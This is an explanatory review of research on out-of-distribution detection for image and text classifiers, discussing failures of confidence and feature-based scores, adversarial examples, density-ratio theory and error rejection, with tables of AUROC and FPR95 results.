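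A classifier can be unsure about an in-distribution input and confident about an out-of-distribution one. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor is an ordinary ImageNet image, but a good classifier should be unsure how to label it because three ImageNet classes fit. A classifier of cars and trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck because the dog happens to have some feature that distinguishes trucks from cars.

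Feature scores fail when the network discards the relevant difference. Suppose a classifier separates ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour alone. A red ball and a ripe tomato then get the same h, so every score computed from h or the logits is the same for both. Only a detector that also uses the pixels or earlier layers, as GRAM does, could tell them apart.

These cases show that the scores can fail, but only experiments can show how often they do.

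### When unknown objects have familiar features

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The model classified the known classes with 95% accuracy, but the features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. This is close to a worst case, since any feature shared by all animals is enough to recognise a cat when the other classes are vehicles.

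They also tested four ImageNet networks. One of the OOD sets was ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21k classes that do not overlap with the 1,000 known classes. For each network, they trained a linear probe on labelled ID and OOD features. On the harder sets, even the probe could not separate the two groups cleanly, and they call its remaining error "irreducible" for any feature-based method.

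That is too strong, because a linear probe is not the best possible detector. If ID features lie at −3 and 3 along a line and OOD features lie at 0, a linear probe has an AUROC of 50%, while the distance to the nearest class mean separates the groups perfectly. The overlap on ImageNet-OOD may well be real, but the probe's error is not a lower limit on the error of other detectors.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing directions in feature space that don't help to separate ID from OOD inputs. They ran principal component analysis on the ID and OOD features together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. However, with a small Vision Transformer, the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures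 and iNaturalist.

The outliers helped determine both the directions and their number, so a post-hoc user could not copy this procedure. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use only ID data to discount some directions, gave the Vision Transformers little or no improvement. A more direct control would be to apply the same truncation using only ID features, to show how much of the ten-point gain requires outliers.

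### Uncertain about the class, or unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues tested output scores on ambiguous ID images, using human annotations that list every valid label for an ImageNet photograph. Images with several valid labels had clearly higher uncertainty than other ID images. The AUROC for separating the images with several valid labels from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

Confident predictions on outliers were also common. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. On the "striped" class of Textures, the output scores were close to chance. The problem was less severe on Textures as a whole, where the maximum logit had an average FPR95 of 49%.

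A language experiment is less convincing. BART, a language model trained on the MultiNLI dataset, decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a similar dataset made from image captions, every output score had an FPR95 of about 95%, the same as random scores. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift, and a user who wants the model to handle new kinds of text would want it to accept these inputs. QNLI, which comes from question answering, is a better example of a changed task, and the tabulated FPR95 values for it were between 83% and 88%.

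Krumpl and colleagues tested more directly what the scores measure. For each of their 56 ResNet-50s, they split the ID test images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, then compared each group with the outliers. They also measured how well each score separates the two ID groups.

| Score | AUROC, correct ID against OOD | AUROC, misclassified ID against OOD | AUROC, correct against misclassified ID |
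|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

MSP's drop of 23 points supports the claim that it largely measures uncertainty about the class. It has the best AUROC of the three on correctly classified images, but including the misclassified ones lowers its overall AUROC to roughly 85%, below KNN's 87.9%. Still, its AUROC of 67.7% on misclassified images is well above chance. MSP tends to be lower for outliers than for these images, so it does more than detect classification errors.

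GRAM's scores are unrelated to whether the classifier is right, but this does not prove that they measure being out of distribution. A score that measured only image sharpness could show the same pattern if the outliers differed in sharpness and the misclassified images did not. Two of the four OOD categories in this average consist of digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images, which differ from ImageNet photographs in many superficial ways.

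Across all 21 detectors, the gap between the two ID groups averaged about ten points. Networks that made outliers easy to separate from correctly classified images also tended to make them easy to separate from misclassified ones, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Therefore, most of the variation between training recipes cannot come from detectors confusing misclassified images with outliers.

### Hybrid scores, larger models and more data

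If output and feature scores make different mistakes, combining them should help. Li and colleagues summed normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores, which improved detection on Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which combines the two kinds of information differently, did not consistently beat the separate scores either. No combination can help when the known and unknown objects have the same features.

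Larger models reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit's FPR95 was 80.4% with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the giant version of DINOv2, a Vision Transformer pretrained on a very large image collection. Even with that network, the linear probe's AUROC was below 95%, and all six detectors did worse than the probe.

In a survey of 54 networks, pretraining on ImageNet-21k sharply raised AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but hardly changed accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining data containing the OOD classes. The same explanation may apply to SSB-hard.

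More ID data can even remove the advantage of using *epistemic* uncertainty, or uncertainty about which weights are right, to detect OOD inputs. This uncertainty normally shrinks as the training set grows. Li and colleagues trained a linear layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks from a ResNet-18's features and averaged its predictions over a distribution of plausible weights. With more training data, this distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary layer with a single set of weights.

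They argue that with unlimited data this uncertainty would vanish, although outliers would still exist. The uncertainty vanishes everywhere only if the training features vary in every direction. If a third feature is always zero during training, no amount of data can determine its weight, so an input with a large third feature still gets an uncertain prediction. Real features probably vary at least slightly in most directions, so the argument is stronger in practice than this example suggests.

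Training a network on outliers mainly helps it detect similar outliers. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class of cups and skyscrapers to represent everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that came from other datasets or had been corrupted.

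### Small changes that should not matter

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make the classifier give a wrong answer. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a score that depended only on what a picture shows would not change. Its AUROC for separating altered images from clean ones would be 50%.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors on such images, counting the altered ones as OOD. These are some of their AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

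| Score | Many small steps | One step | Smallest change that works | Visible patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% | 22.2% |
| Energy | 0.1% | 74.4% | 63.8% | 10.6% |
| GRAM | 0.1% | 59.7% | 55.0% | 4.4% |
| KNN | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 73.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% | 90.0% |

With the many-step alteration, nearly every altered image had a higher energy score than nearly every clean one, which indicates a more familiar image, even though the network misclassified almost all of the altered images. This is probably because repeated steps push an image deep into the region of a wrong class, where the classifier is very confident. The smallest change that causes a misclassification leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low, so MSP and energy are somewhat better than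 chance at flagging it.

Mahalanobis distance detected the many-step images almost perfectly, perhaps because they have unusual combinations of features. But it was at chance on the smallest changes, and on CIFAR-10 its AUROC for the many-step images was only 84.5%. GRAM's failure may not apply to the version in the 56-network study, because Lorenz and colleagues used the OpenOOD software, which has a different version.

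An AUROC near 50% is not necessarily a failure here, because an image of a dog with a few altered pixels still belongs to a known class. But a user who wants protection from wrong answers would want the detector to reject that image. None of these alterations was designed to fool the detector itself, so the results for Mahalanobis distance do not show that it would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

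### Could any detector answer the right question?

Li and colleagues conclude that detectors should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. If p(x) is the density of ID inputs, q(x) the density of outliers and π the outliers' share of all inputs, that probability is

P(OOD | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)).

Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by q(x)/p(x). A detector fitted only to ID data can estimate p but has no information about q.

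Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that a perfect model of p does not guarantee the best detection. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The detector scores each input by its density under a normal distribution centred on μ. Setting μ = 0 describes the ID data exactly, but the AUROC is highest when μ is far below zero, because larger values then get lower densities and outliers tend to be larger.

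The advantage depends on knowing where the outliers are. Working out the AUROCs, including for outliers in other places, gives:

| Outliers centred on | μ = 0 | μ far below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.5% | 92.1% |
| −2 | 85.5% | 7.9% |
| 2 and −2, half each | 85.5% | 50.0% |

Someone who knows nothing about the outliers has good reason to choose μ = 0, so the example supports a reply to Li and colleagues as much as it supports their criticism. No detector can be best for every q, so post-hoc detectors have to rely on assumptions about what outliers look like, and it is unfair to criticize them for not using information that nobody has.

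The reply doesn't justify every score, because some assumptions are worse than others. For a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance in the Mahalanobis detector with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. The Gaussian model fitted the ID features progressively worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Normalising features in Mahalanobis++ often improved both the fit and detection, so a better fit can help, but it doesn't reliably predict better detection.

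Even p depends on what the user considers relevant. In another of their examples, the training data contain 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a density over breeds makes every dog look far more unusual than any cat. That difference is irrelevant to a user who wants to find animals other than dogs and cats.

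### Rejecting mistakes instead

Some users don't need to know where an input came from. In 2022, before Li and colleagues' criticism, Zhu and colleagues argued that the purpose of detection is to reject predictions that are likely to be wrong. Under the usual evaluation, a detector should accept ID images even when the classifier gets them wrong, so it scores lower for flagging those errors.

Changing which images count as ID can reverse a ranking. On a ResNet-50 with four OOD sets, MSP's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet validation images counted as ID, but 16.6 points better when only the correctly classified ones did. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet, and MSP tends to score those images low, so leaving them out allows a much stricter threshold.

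For this purpose, MSP's sensitivity to mistakes is an advantage. No detector consistently beat MSP by a large margin on the error rate that Zhu and colleagues use. With a Swin-B transformer, for example, ViM had the lowest error rate by only 0.14 points.

This reply works better for ambiguous ID images than for confident mistakes. Rejecting the photograph of the desk may be sensible if the classifier is likely to pick the wrong label. But the dog that the classifier confidently labels a truck is both an outlier and an error, so MSP is wrong to accept it under either definition. Error rejection also doesn't suit a biologist looking for new species, who needs to separate them from poor photographs of known ones.

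An imperfect score can still help a reviewer with limited time choose which inputs to check. In Li and colleagues' results, with a threshold that rejects 5% of ID images, MSP on a ResNet-50 rejects 22.6% of ImageNet-OOD, and the maximum logit on the giant DINOv2 network rejects 55.2%. Random rejection at the same rate would reject 5%. However, the system still accepts 77.4% of the outliers with the ResNet-50 and 44.8% with DINOv2.
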